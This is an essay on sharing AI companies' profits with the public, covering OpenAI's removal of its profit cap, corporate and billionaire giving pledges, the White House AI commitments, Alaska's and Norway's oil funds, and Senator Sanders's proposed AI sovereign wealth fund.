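Each investor had a separate cap, so the nonprofit might have received some money from one investor's stake while others were still below their caps. The formula assumes that the nonprofit gets nothing until every capped investor has been paid in full, so the table somewhat understates the value of the nonprofit's old claim.

Rising caps increase the value OpenAI would have to reach before the old claim was worth more than the new one. If all the capped claims grew by 20 percent a year, $1 trillion in claims would become $6.2 trillion after ten years, and OpenAI would have to be worth $8.4 trillion. That threshold would be lower if only some of the claims grew.

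New investors would have added capped claims to *C* under the old terms, and they now dilute the Foundation's 26 percent stake. For a stake of *s*, the old claim is worth more than the stake once *V* exceeds *C*/(1 − *s*). For a 20 percent stake, that threshold is 1.25*C*.

The warrant gives back part of what the Foundation lost when the caps were removed. Above the caps, the nonprofit would have gained every extra dollar, whereas it now gains 26 cents of each. To make up the difference, the warrant would have to supply another 74 cents of each extra dollar beyond the tenfold threshold. That seems unlikely, since the other shareholders would then gain nothing from further growth.

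The formula also gives OpenAI the same value with and without the cap, although OpenAI argues that the cap would have prevented it from raising enough money to grow.

### OpenAI's reasons for the change

OpenAI said in a September 2025 statement that the recapitalization would let it raise the capital its mission required. If that capital makes the company much more valuable, the nonprofit might receive more from a smaller share.

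How much more valuable the new company has to be depends on how well OpenAI would have done under the cap. Assume again that *C* is $1 trillion. If OpenAI would have reached $1.5 trillion under the cap, the nonprofit would have received $500 billion, and its 26 percent of the new company is worth that much if the company reaches about $1.9 trillion. Better access to capital could plausibly make that difference. But if OpenAI would have reached $5 trillion under the cap, the new company has to reach about $15.4 trillion for the nonprofit to do as well. The argument from capital is therefore much weaker for a windfall than for a moderate success.

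The case for simpler shares is also fairly strong. Investors and employees find it hard to value a claim with its own cap, growth rate and place in a long line of other claims. But OpenAI could have simplified the caps without abolishing them, for instance by giving everyone the same multiple or giving the Foundation a much larger warrant.

At an OpenAI event the week the deal closed, executives also presented the change as a way for the nonprofit to start using its resources at once. Under the cap, it might have waited decades and then received nothing. Even Not For Private Gain, which calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", counts the chance to spend money sooner as a benefit.

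### The objections

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compares the deal to persuading a mugger to take half your money instead of all of it, then calling the exchange a recapitalization. In terms of the formula, he is claiming that the caps added up to much less than OpenAI was likely to be worth. That could well be true, but it depends on the same undisclosed total and on how likely one thinks a windfall is.

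Others doubt that the Foundation really controls the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delayed models counts against his claim, at least on safety. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), experts and advocates said that the company could end up making the decisions and that OpenAI might be misusing its charitable tax exemptions.

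Some critics thought the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as a public charity, though she has concerns about some of the rules for both types of organization.

The objection about control also applies to how the cap ended. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors approved the terms unanimously, advised by independent financial advisers. All of them except Kolter then also joined the new company's board. They had a duty to the nonprofit, but they had good reason to want a company that investors would fund.

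That board's membership had changed two years earlier, after the directors fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. Nadella testified that he had suggested "mostly general business leaders" as replacements. Musk's lawyers said Nadella's choices served Microsoft's financial interests, but Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

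None of this proves that the directors sold the nonprofit's claim for too little. But a separate body that owned only the profits above the cap, and had no role in running OpenAI, would probably have bargained harder and could have refused to sell. The distributor under the windfall clause would be such a body.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake is worth about $30 billion. Musk asked for damages to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to be removed from the board. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk, who owned a rival AI company, had really wanted control.

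According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his earlier testimony that OpenAI would not be violating its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is."

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal was publicly known by early December 2026.

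So the case left open whether OpenAI was free to drop the cap and whether the nonprofit received enough for it. It also showed how a time limit can defeat a complaint about a long-term promise. A company can loosen such a promise in stages, and outsiders may learn about each stage late. (Courts sometimes start the clock only when the person suing could have discovered the problem, but that is one more thing to fight over.)

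### What the Foundation owns and gives

OpenAI's nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. At the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The nonprofit now has more assets than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University.

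Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. That is about 23 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, which suggests new shares have diluted the original 26 percent. This inference is rough because the figures are rounded and it is unclear whether the $200 billion includes the warrant.

The stake could shrink in another way. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hasn't said where it would get the 5 percent it reportedly offered the US government. If those shares came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its holding, and OpenAI's other shareholders would give up nothing. The public would receive shares that OpenAI had already set aside for the public's benefit.

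The Foundation's giving is growing quickly from a very low base. It awarded about $41 million in 2025. Most of that came in December, when it announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, for work such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year (Fortune, 2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, ahead of schedule, but had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026).

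The 5 percent rule would require a private foundation with $167 billion to spend about $8.4 billion a year, but it doesn't apply to public charities. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Giving away $8 billion well in its first year would have been difficult, especially since its wealth is in shares that don't trade on a stock exchange.

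At $1 billion a year, though, the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years. Taylor had presented the recapitalization as a way to give the nonprofit major resources "before AGI arrives", and Not For Private Gain notes that Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. If he is roughly right, the Foundation will have spent very little by then, and getting money earlier will have helped it less than OpenAI's defense implies.

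The campaign also questions some of the Foundation's spending. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed company money to it. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid from its own budget, the Foundation's contribution saved money for the company's other shareholders.

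A stock market listing would make the Foundation's shares easier to sell. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but had not decided when to list, according to Inside Philanthropy. Its prospectus would probably have to disclose the Foundation's exact stake and the terms of the warrant. Public shareholders would also have bought their shares at a price based on uncapped returns, which would make it very hard for OpenAI to bring back a cap.

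## How well similar promises by companies and founders have been kept

No company has signed a windfall clause, and OpenAI's nonprofit is not known to have received any money from the company's profit cap before OpenAI dropped it. The best evidence of how AI companies' pledges might turn out therefore comes from other large voluntary promises. Google's 2004 promise most resembles Anthropic's fund, and the Giving Pledge, which billionaires have signed since 2010, most resembles the Anthropic co-founders' promise. The 2023 safety commitments to the White House involved no money, but many of the same AI companies made them.

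### Google's 1 percent

Before Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors in the *Founders' IPO Letter* that the company was setting up a foundation. They said they intended to give it employees' time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form", and hoped it might one day do more for the world than Google itself.

Anthropic's 2026 announcement was similar. Both companies made their promise shortly before a public offering, expressed it as a percentage of their own equity, and kept most of the money outside a traditional charity. However, Anthropic promised a percentage five times as large and has already issued the shares.

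Google took a year to define its promise. In *About Google.org*, Sandberg (2005) announced that the company would donate or invest the value of 3 million shares over up to 20 years, plus 1 percent of each year's profits. The 3 million shares were 1 percent of those outstanding after its initial public offering. NextBillion (2005) reported that they were worth more than $900 million at the time and that there was no fixed schedule for using them.

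By then, Sandberg had put the money under Google.org, a wider umbrella than the foundation mentioned in the 2004 letter. Google.org could also back for-profit companies and pay for Google's own projects. Google gave the foundation $90 million and expected to give it nothing more "for the foreseeable future". A spokesman explained in Search Engine Watch's *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google* that the company had decided to expand its philanthropy beyond a foundation.

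Google had practical reasons for this. A division of the company could invest in start-ups, lobby Congress and use Google's engineers, all of which are harder for a charity. Brakman Reiser (2009), in *For-Profit Philanthropy*, found a mismatch between what Google wanted to do and what nonprofit law was designed for. Google executives also came to think a separate charity was the wrong place for most of the money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

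Marcus Owens, a tax lawyer, warned in an article quoted on TaxProf Blog that this choice would leave the money at the "beck and call" of Google's directors and shareholders. Skeptics wondered whether the directors would take some of it back in a downturn.

Google changed its mind about how to spend the money, though it is not known to have taken any back. In January 2008, Google.org announced five initiatives that were meant to guide its grants for five to ten years, the journalist Suzie Boss writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. After a review that autumn, it ended new support for entrepreneurs in poor countries, with little warning to the nonprofits that had hoped for it. The director stepped aside a few months later, most of the original leaders left, and Google.org moved from making grants to developing products. That move may have been sensible for a company full of engineers,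 but the nonprofits had no say in it.

### How much Google delivered

Google.org started slowly, making about $100 million in grants and investments from 2005 to early 2010. One percent of Google's profits for 2005 to 2009 was about $195 million, before counting any of the shares.

Google said it was meeting its goal anyway, because its giving of all kinds had reached $170 million in 2009. This seems roughly right, since the goal for that year came to about $140 million, made up of 1 percent of profit ($65 million) and a twentieth of the 3 million shares (about $75 million). But the $170 million included free advertising for charities, university scholarships and the matching of employees' own donations. The foundation that Page and Brin had told investors about awarded only $1.3 million that year. Google told Boss that it had no tally for earlier years.

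A longer record is now available. Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) puts the funding that Google.org and Google's employees provided from 2004 to 2024 at nearly $6 billion. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $540 billion in those years, so the promised 1 percent of profits was about $5.4 billion. What the shares added depends on when Google was supposed to use them. (Stock splits have turned the original 3 million shares into 120 million.)

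| When Google used the shares | Value of the shares | Shares plus 1% of profits |
|---|---|---|
| All in October 2005 | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| In equal parts from 2005 to 2024 | About $6 billion | About $11 billion |
| All at the end of 2024 | About $23 billion | About $28 billion |

Google's cash giving falls short of all three totals. On the middle schedule, probably the most natural reading of a 20-year promise, Google gave a little over half of what it pledged. The true share could be lower because the $6 billion includes money from employees, or higher because it may leave out investments and the cost of Google's own projects, both of which Sandberg's terms allowed. The figures also end ten months before the 20-year period did, in October 2025.

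Google also reports $18 billion in donated products, such as software and advertising. Including these brings the total to about $24 billion, more than twice what the middle schedule required. A donated advertisement is worth something to a charity, but it costs Google much less than its list price if the space would otherwise have gone unsold or been sold cheaply.

Google gave away a lot of money and can argue that it kept its promise, but only because the promise was loose. Its wording, "in some form," let Google decide what counted, and nobody outside the company had a right to a full account.

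Anthropic's promise is more specific than Google's about the amount, since its fund holds a known number of shares and will gain if their price rises, but it is equally vague about timing. Google.org's $100 million was about 9 percent of the money available from the shares and the first five years' profits. If Anthropic's fund spent the same percentage of its roughly $100 billion, it would give away about $9 billion in its first five years.

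### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. The Institute for Policy Studies, a research group that campaigns against inequality, counted 256 individuals, couples and families who had signed by July 2025. The pledge is voluntary, and its organizers don't track who has given what.

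*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan et al., 2025) compares each signatory's gifts with the sum of those gifts and the signatory's remaining wealth. It relies on foundations' tax filings, press releases and other public statements.

Of the 57 American signatories who joined the Giving Pledge in 2010, 32 were still alive and billionaires. Only one couple among them, Laura and John Arnold, had given half of their wealth, and the average for the 32 was 17.8 percent. According to Fortune (2025), the Giving Pledge objected that the study used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The first objection is fair because donors can give privately, but the study did include gifts to foundations, which made up $164 billion of the $206 billion it counted.

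Two features of the method make the living signatories look worse than they are. The figure of one in 32 leaves out seven other families from 2010 who are no longer billionaires, largely because they gave so much away. The method also counts gifts at their value when given but remaining wealth at today's value. Suppose a family had $2 billion in 2010 and gave away half at once. If the other $1 billion grew as fast as the group's wealth did, it would now be $3.8 billion, and the family would count as having given away 21 percent.

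No living signatory has broken the pledge, because they can still leave the money in their wills, so those who have died are a better test. By July 2025, 22 American signatories had died. Eight had given at least half, including gifts from their estates, and thirteen had given less, though some estates were unsettled. The study's totals don't account for the remaining one. The average was 43 percent.

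Eight out of 22 is about 36 percent. With so few people, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 57 percent, even if these 22 were typical of everyone who signed. They may not be typical, since they were mostly older and some had made their fortunes long before they signed.

Signatories can also leave, and a promise that depends on reputation weakens when a donor's friends stop admiring it. The investor Peter Thiel has been urging signatories to quit, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026). The letter of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without a public explanation, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. A year later, Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison said he was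 "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute. More than a hundred billionaires signed in the first five years, but only a few dozen have in the last five.

The Anthropic co-founders' pledge is very similar in form to the Giving Pledge. It is voluntary and revocable, covers a share of personal wealth, and has no deadline. The seven co-founders pledged 80 percent instead of 50. They also work together, and their employees have made pledges of their own, which may add some pressure to follow through. If the co-founders gave 43 percent of their shares, like the average Giving Pledge signatory who has died, they would give about $60 billion at the offer price, compared with the $112 billion they pledged.

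The growth of their wealth also probably makes their promises harder to keep. The 32 living billionaires' combined fortune grew by 283 percent in 15 years, or a little over 9 percent a year, despite their gifts. Someone whose shares grow that fast has to give away nearly 9 percent of them every year to stop getting richer. Few organizations are ready to spend such sums well.

### What happened to Warren Buffett's promise

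Buffett, who ran the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, died on 1 December 2026. In *My Philanthropic Pledge* (Buffett, 2010), he promised to give more than 99 percent of his wealth to philanthropy during his life or at his death, far more than the Giving Pledge's minimum.

Four years earlier, he had earmarked $36 billion of Berkshire stock, 83 percent of his wealth at the time. He then gave part of it away every year, mostly to the Gates Foundation. According to Collins and colleagues, he attached an unusual condition that required the foundation to spend the whole of his previous gift each year, on top of the 5 percent of its assets that the law already required. A similar rule would prevent an AI company's fund from simply accumulating shares.

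Buffett had given away at least $66 billion by the time he died and left a fortune of about $157.5 billion, according to *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026). By the institute's method, he had given about 30 percent. His remaining shares are due to go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. If they do, he will have kept his promise almost in full.

Buffett has kept to the amount he pledged more closely than to the other terms. In 2010, he wanted the money spent within ten years of his estate being settled. The 2034 deadline applies only to handing over the shares, so the foundations can spend the proceeds later. In 2024, he also announced that the Gates Foundation would receive nothing more after his death and that his children would direct the rest. The foundation kept what it had already received but lost what would probably have been the largest gift in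 its history.

People can give away most of their wealth without making a public pledge. The investor George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge, but he has given away 76 percent of his fortune, according to a Forbes estimate reported by Fortune (2026). Large donors probably differ from others mainly in how much they already wanted to give.

### What AI companies did after promising the White House

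In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to break their models' safeguards before release, to protect the models from theft, and to report on what the models could do. There were no penalties for breaking these promises, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

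Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the commitments two years later in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model. The average score in that area was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

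A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, but a company may have acted without publishing anything. This is most relevant to security, because describing defenses in detail can help attackers. Several of the 11 companies also do little model development, so the promise barely applied to their business. The scores are therefore a better measure of how much outsiders can verify than of how often companies broke promises.

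They may also overstate how much the promises achieved. Testing a model before release makes business sense, and the leading companies would have done some of it anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they changed because of a commitment, which would help to distinguish those changes from what the companies would have done without it.

OpenAI's high score counts in its favor, but is weak evidence about whether it would keep a promise to share money, since safety reports cost little. The findings are more useful as a guide to wording pledges. The White House commitments were often too vague for anyone to say what would count as keeping them, and Google's "in some form" was similarly vague.

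### Do completed transfers last longer than promises?

These cases fit the idea that transfers to an outside owner are more likely to last than statements of intent. The Gates Foundation kept what Buffett had already given it when he chose other recipients for the rest. The $90 million that Google gave to a separate charity stayed there, while the company kept changing its plans for the larger sum it controlled. OpenAI's nonprofit lost its claim on future profits above the cap but received shares that it now owns.

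Foundations set up by donors also tend to spend more than the legal minimum of 5 percent of their assets a year. The 44 private foundations of the living 2010 signatories paid out a median of 9.2 percent in 2023. The median was 6.5 percent for the foundations of signatories who had died. An LLC like Anthropic's has no minimum, and Collins and colleagues found that outsiders can usually learn what such companies give to charity only if the owners disclose it.

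But an outside owner can leave money largely unused for a long time, as the Google Foundation did in 2009. Donors also still control many of the foundations they fund. About 80 percent of the 2010 signatories' gifts went to private foundations, mostly ones that they or their relatives run. A donor can't take back money given to such a foundation, but the same family still decides who gets it and when.

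Comparing completed gifts with promises is also partly circular, because a gift counts as kept only once the donor has made it. It would be fairer to compare donors who transfer early with donors who promise to transfer later, but the most committed donors are probably the ones who give early, which distorts that comparison too. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops and gave away all $8 billion of it before he died, would presumably have kept a promise to give later. Requiring reluctant donors to transfer shares early would work only if they agreed to it.

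Some statements of intent have been kept. Eight of the 22 signatories who died had given at least half, with no contract known to have required it, and Google paid out billions of dollars on the basis of a sentence in a letter to investors. On this evidence, a reasonable guess is that a sincere but unenforceable promise from a rich founder or company will produce about half of what it seems to offer, though the result could be much higher or lower.

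That guess rests on one company, 22 billionaires who have died and a safety scorecard. All three were prominent enough to be studied. Promises that a company made quietly and then forgot leave little trace, so the full record may be worse. None of these donors had to give up 10 percent of the profits of the most valuable company in history. Google's 1 percent was small enough for shareholders to ignore, and the Giving Pledge covers money that its signatories could never spend on themselves. A windfall payment would be much larger and would come out of other people's returns, so more people would have a reason to resist it.

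## Whether a claim set in law is more secure than a pledge

Alaska law entitles residents to a yearly share of the income from the state's oil wealth. In 2026 the legal formula came to about $3,650 a person, but the legislature agreed to pay $1,200, a third of that amount, as Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*. Signatories of the Giving Pledge, which is voluntary, came closer to what they had promised. Those who have died gave 43 percent of their wealth on average, after pledging at least half. Critics who want the public to have a legal right to AI's profits therefore need to explain what a law would add to a pledge.

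A legislature could create such a right in three main ways, and could combine them.

| Legal form | Who sets the rate | Who can change it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on excess profits | The legislature, which also defines normal profit | Any later legislature | Report less profit in that country |
| Compulsory transfer of shares to a public fund | The legislature, perhaps only once | A later legislature, though it would have to sell or return the shares to undo past transfers | Move abroad, or pay out cash to shareholders before the law takes effect |
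| Fund with a dividend rule | The legislature, or voters through the constitution | Depends on where the rule is written | Avoid the tax or share transfer that supplies the fund |

### A tax on excess profits

An excess profits tax applies a special rate to profit above a level defined as normal, such as a 10 percent return on the money invested in a company. If a company had $100 billion invested in it and earned $40 billion, its excess profit would be $30 billion, and a 50 percent rate would raise $15 billion. The money normally goes into the general budget, so no individual can claim a share of it.

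A government can weaken the tax without changing the rate by raising the return that counts as normal, which voters are less likely to notice. Companies can also shrink their reported profit. An AI company might move the rights to its models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pay the subsidiary so much to use them that little profit remains at home.

The United States introduced a windfall profit tax on oil in 1980. The tax applied to the price of each barrel, not to profit. Producers paid up to 70 percent of the difference between the selling price and a base price set by law. The government expected to collect $393 billion by 1990 but collected about $80 billion, mainly because oil prices fell instead of continuing to rise as forecast. Congress cut the rate on newly discovered oil in 1981 and repealed the whole tax in 1988, when it was raising almost nothing.

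A windfall tax should raise little when there is no windfall, so the low revenue was not a failure in itself. But Congress had repealed the tax, so none was in place when oil prices soared again in the 2000s. Governments sometimes raise or extend these taxes instead of repealing them. Britain introduced a 25 percent levy on oil and gas profits in 2022, and by the end of 2024 it had raised the rate to 38 percent and postponed the end date from 2025 to 2030.

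### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties, and some related revenue, into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without another amendment. The fund started with $734,000 and has grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026).

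The dividend has weaker protection, because it comes from an ordinary statute. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* describes the formula:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the past five fiscal years and take 21 percent of it.
2. Set aside half of that for dividends.
3. Divide the money equally among eligible residents.

If the fund earned $5 billion in each of the five years, about $2.6 billion would go to dividends, or roughly $4,200 for each of 630,000 people.

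The state first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer. Two recent arrivals sued, and the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state therefore paid everyone the same first dividend, $1,000, in 1982.

The state followed its formula through 2015, when each recipient got $2,072. In 2016, with oil revenue down sharply, the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Alaskans received $1,022 each.

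State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued for the rest. They argued that the statute transferred the money automatically, which left the governor nothing to veto. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. Alaska's constitution forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted the legislature and governor to weigh all spending every year. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception to this rule for money going into the fund but not for income coming out, so the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

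The ruling depended partly on what voters in 1976 understood "provided" to mean. The court took it to mean "supplied". McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, calls that reading neither common nor ordinary in that context. But even if the plaintiffs had won, a later legislature could have repealed the formula.

Since then, legislators have bargained over the dividend every year. It has ranged from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the 2025 amount was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, although the governor had proposed about $3,900. In 2026 the House wanted $1,500 and the Senate $1,000. They settled on $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, which high oil prices had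 made affordable. The full formula amount would have cost $2.4 billion of a roughly $13 billion budget.

When Alaska cuts the dividend, the state can spend the money on schools and other services, whereas a company that withholds a gift keeps the money for its shareholders. In fiscal 2026 the fund provided $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue the state can spend freely, and only about a sixth of that $3.8 billion went out as dividends. The cuts still hurt, especially for poorer families, because everyone loses the same number of dollars.

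### Norway's fund pays nobody directly

Zuckerman notes that Norway's oil fund holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each citizen. The fund makes no individual payments. Under a 2001 guideline, the government may spend the fund's expected annual return after inflation, originally estimated at 4 percent of the fund and since 2017 at 3 percent. That is now about $11,700 per Norwegian, spent through the national budget on public services and pensions. Parliament approves the amount each year and can spend more in a recession.

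Norway's guideline isn't a statute, and no citizen could sue to enforce it. It has still lasted better than Alaska's formula, probably because the main parties agree on it. Norwegians also pay substantial taxes, while Alaska has no state income or sales tax, so cutting the dividend is often the easiest way for its legislators to balance the budget. When a government runs short of money, its other options for cutting spending or raising taxes may matter more than the legal wording.

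### Sanders's plan for half the shares

Senator Sanders's bill combines a compulsory transfer of shares with a public fund. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the transfer would work like this:

1. The tax covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models above a certain size, AI data centers, the chips and other equipment for them, or advanced robotics.
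2. A company that also has other businesses must separate them from its AI business within 90 days.
3. The AI company issues new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owns half of each class. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100.
4. Whenever the company issues shares later, including to its employees, it gives the Treasury the same number.
5. A commission of seven people manages the fund, votes the shares and chooses as many directors as the votes allow.
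6. Congress may spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care and housing.

The bill would cover Nvidia as well as AI developers. It would halve every existing shareholder's stake, including stakes meant for charity. The OpenAI Foundation's original 26 percent would fall to 13 percent, and the 5 percent in Anthropic's fund would fall to 2.5 percent.

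A share transfer is harder to undo than a tax. Repealing a tax would stop the revenue, but if Congress repealed this law, the Treasury would still own the shares until Congress voted to dispose of them. The rule about later share issues would also protect the public's stake from the kind of dilution that has apparently reduced the OpenAI Foundation's stake.

The payments to citizens would be much less secure, because the bill authorizes Congress to spend the money but doesn't release any. Congress would have to approve the payments every year, as Alaska's legislature does.

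It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payment would be more than $1,000 for everyone in America, which would cost about $350 billion. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so it would depend on dividends. Because it would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than two and a half times Nvidia's yearly profit at its current rate. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

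His office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fall in their price would shrink the fund and the yearly limit on payments.

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee that day. No vote on it had been reported by early December. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders would then have to introduce it again.

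### Other proposals for AI profits

In February 2025, President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that no formal fund exists, and that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says an executive order can't create one. Anthropic has called for national wealth funds and is exploring a "digital dividend", which *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) describes as payments to Americans from taxes on the AI sector. Neither that idea nor OpenAI's proposed fund includes a rate.

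In March 2025, three months before he became South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung suggested that the public might own 30 percent of a future Korean equivalent of Nvidia. His government has since set up a fund of 150 trillion won, roughly $100 billion, to invest in AI, chips and other industries, but citizens have no automatic right to its returns. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that AI companies pay part of their revenue to the authors and artists whose work they use for training. This would give people in a country with no leading AI company a legal claim, but only if the companies had used their work.

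### Would it damage the companies?

Sanders's bill would make it expensive for an AI company to raise money by selling shares. Suppose it sold $1 billion of new shares and had to give the Treasury the same number for free. The new investors would supply all the cash, but the Treasury would own half of whatever value the investment created. The money would have to create $2 billion of value before the existing private shareholders broke even. Borrowing would avoid this problem, but young companies often can't borrow much.

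Congress could fix this by having the fund pay for its half of any new shares, or by letting its stake shrink like other shareholders'. A high tax rate need not deter investment if the government shares the costs. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, but companies can immediately deduct most of what they invest, so the state bears much of the loss when a well is dry.

The government can take half of a company's shares without knowing what the company is worth, but the transfer itself could lower that value. The bill requires the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety and environmental sustainability, among other goals, and lets its directors pursue these even against the company's financial interests. If investors valued the companies a third lower as a result, the fund would start at about $4.7 trillion, and the first payment would be about $690 instead of $1,000.

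DeHaven also objects that Alaska and Norway shared revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, which isn't true of AI companies. Whether the public has a moral claim on those companies is a separate dispute. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can also move abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it. It could also count as American if its managers stayed in the United States along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company with substantial business in its new home country could escape these rules.

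The rules would do little about founders who started their next company in Singapore. The bill's definition of an AI company includes foreign ones, but Congress would struggle to make a foreign company issue shares to the US Treasury. An American company could also use the 90 days before the law took effect to pay its spare cash to shareholders, which would make the Treasury's half of the company worth less. Shareholders would probably sue, arguing that taking half a company is a seizure of property that requires compensation.

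Critics worry more about political control than about the money. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that putting government representatives with the same goals on every board could lead rival companies to coordinate, even though the bill forbids it. According to Hembree, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks compared the idea to a central bank digital currency and called it "Central Government AI". Hembree adds that allies might come to distrust American AI companies as the United States distrusted Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm.

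The bill includes safeguards against political influence. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for cause, though the US Supreme Court has been weakening that kind of protection. But the president would choose commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, so if one party held both chambers, its leaders would write every list.

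Non-voting shares, which CEPR favors, would remove most of the danger of political control without reducing the public's claim to dividends. Sanders would probably reject them, because he wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI projects.

### What people can do with a published rule

Alaskans who lose part of their dividend can at least work out how much they have lost, which was about $2,450 each in 2026. Nobody outside Google can calculate any shortfall on the promise it made in 2004.

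The formula also gives people something to campaign for. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, and he was still proposing it in his budget for 2026. The Juneau Independent reported that one legislator defended "the PFD formula that currently exists in law" during that year's debate. In November, Keithley (2026) argued in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* that cutting the dividend to fund the government makes it harder for middle- and lower-income families to pay their bills. None of this has restored the full payment, but Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Someone who received every dividend has collected about $54,000 over 43 years, according to Commonwealth North.

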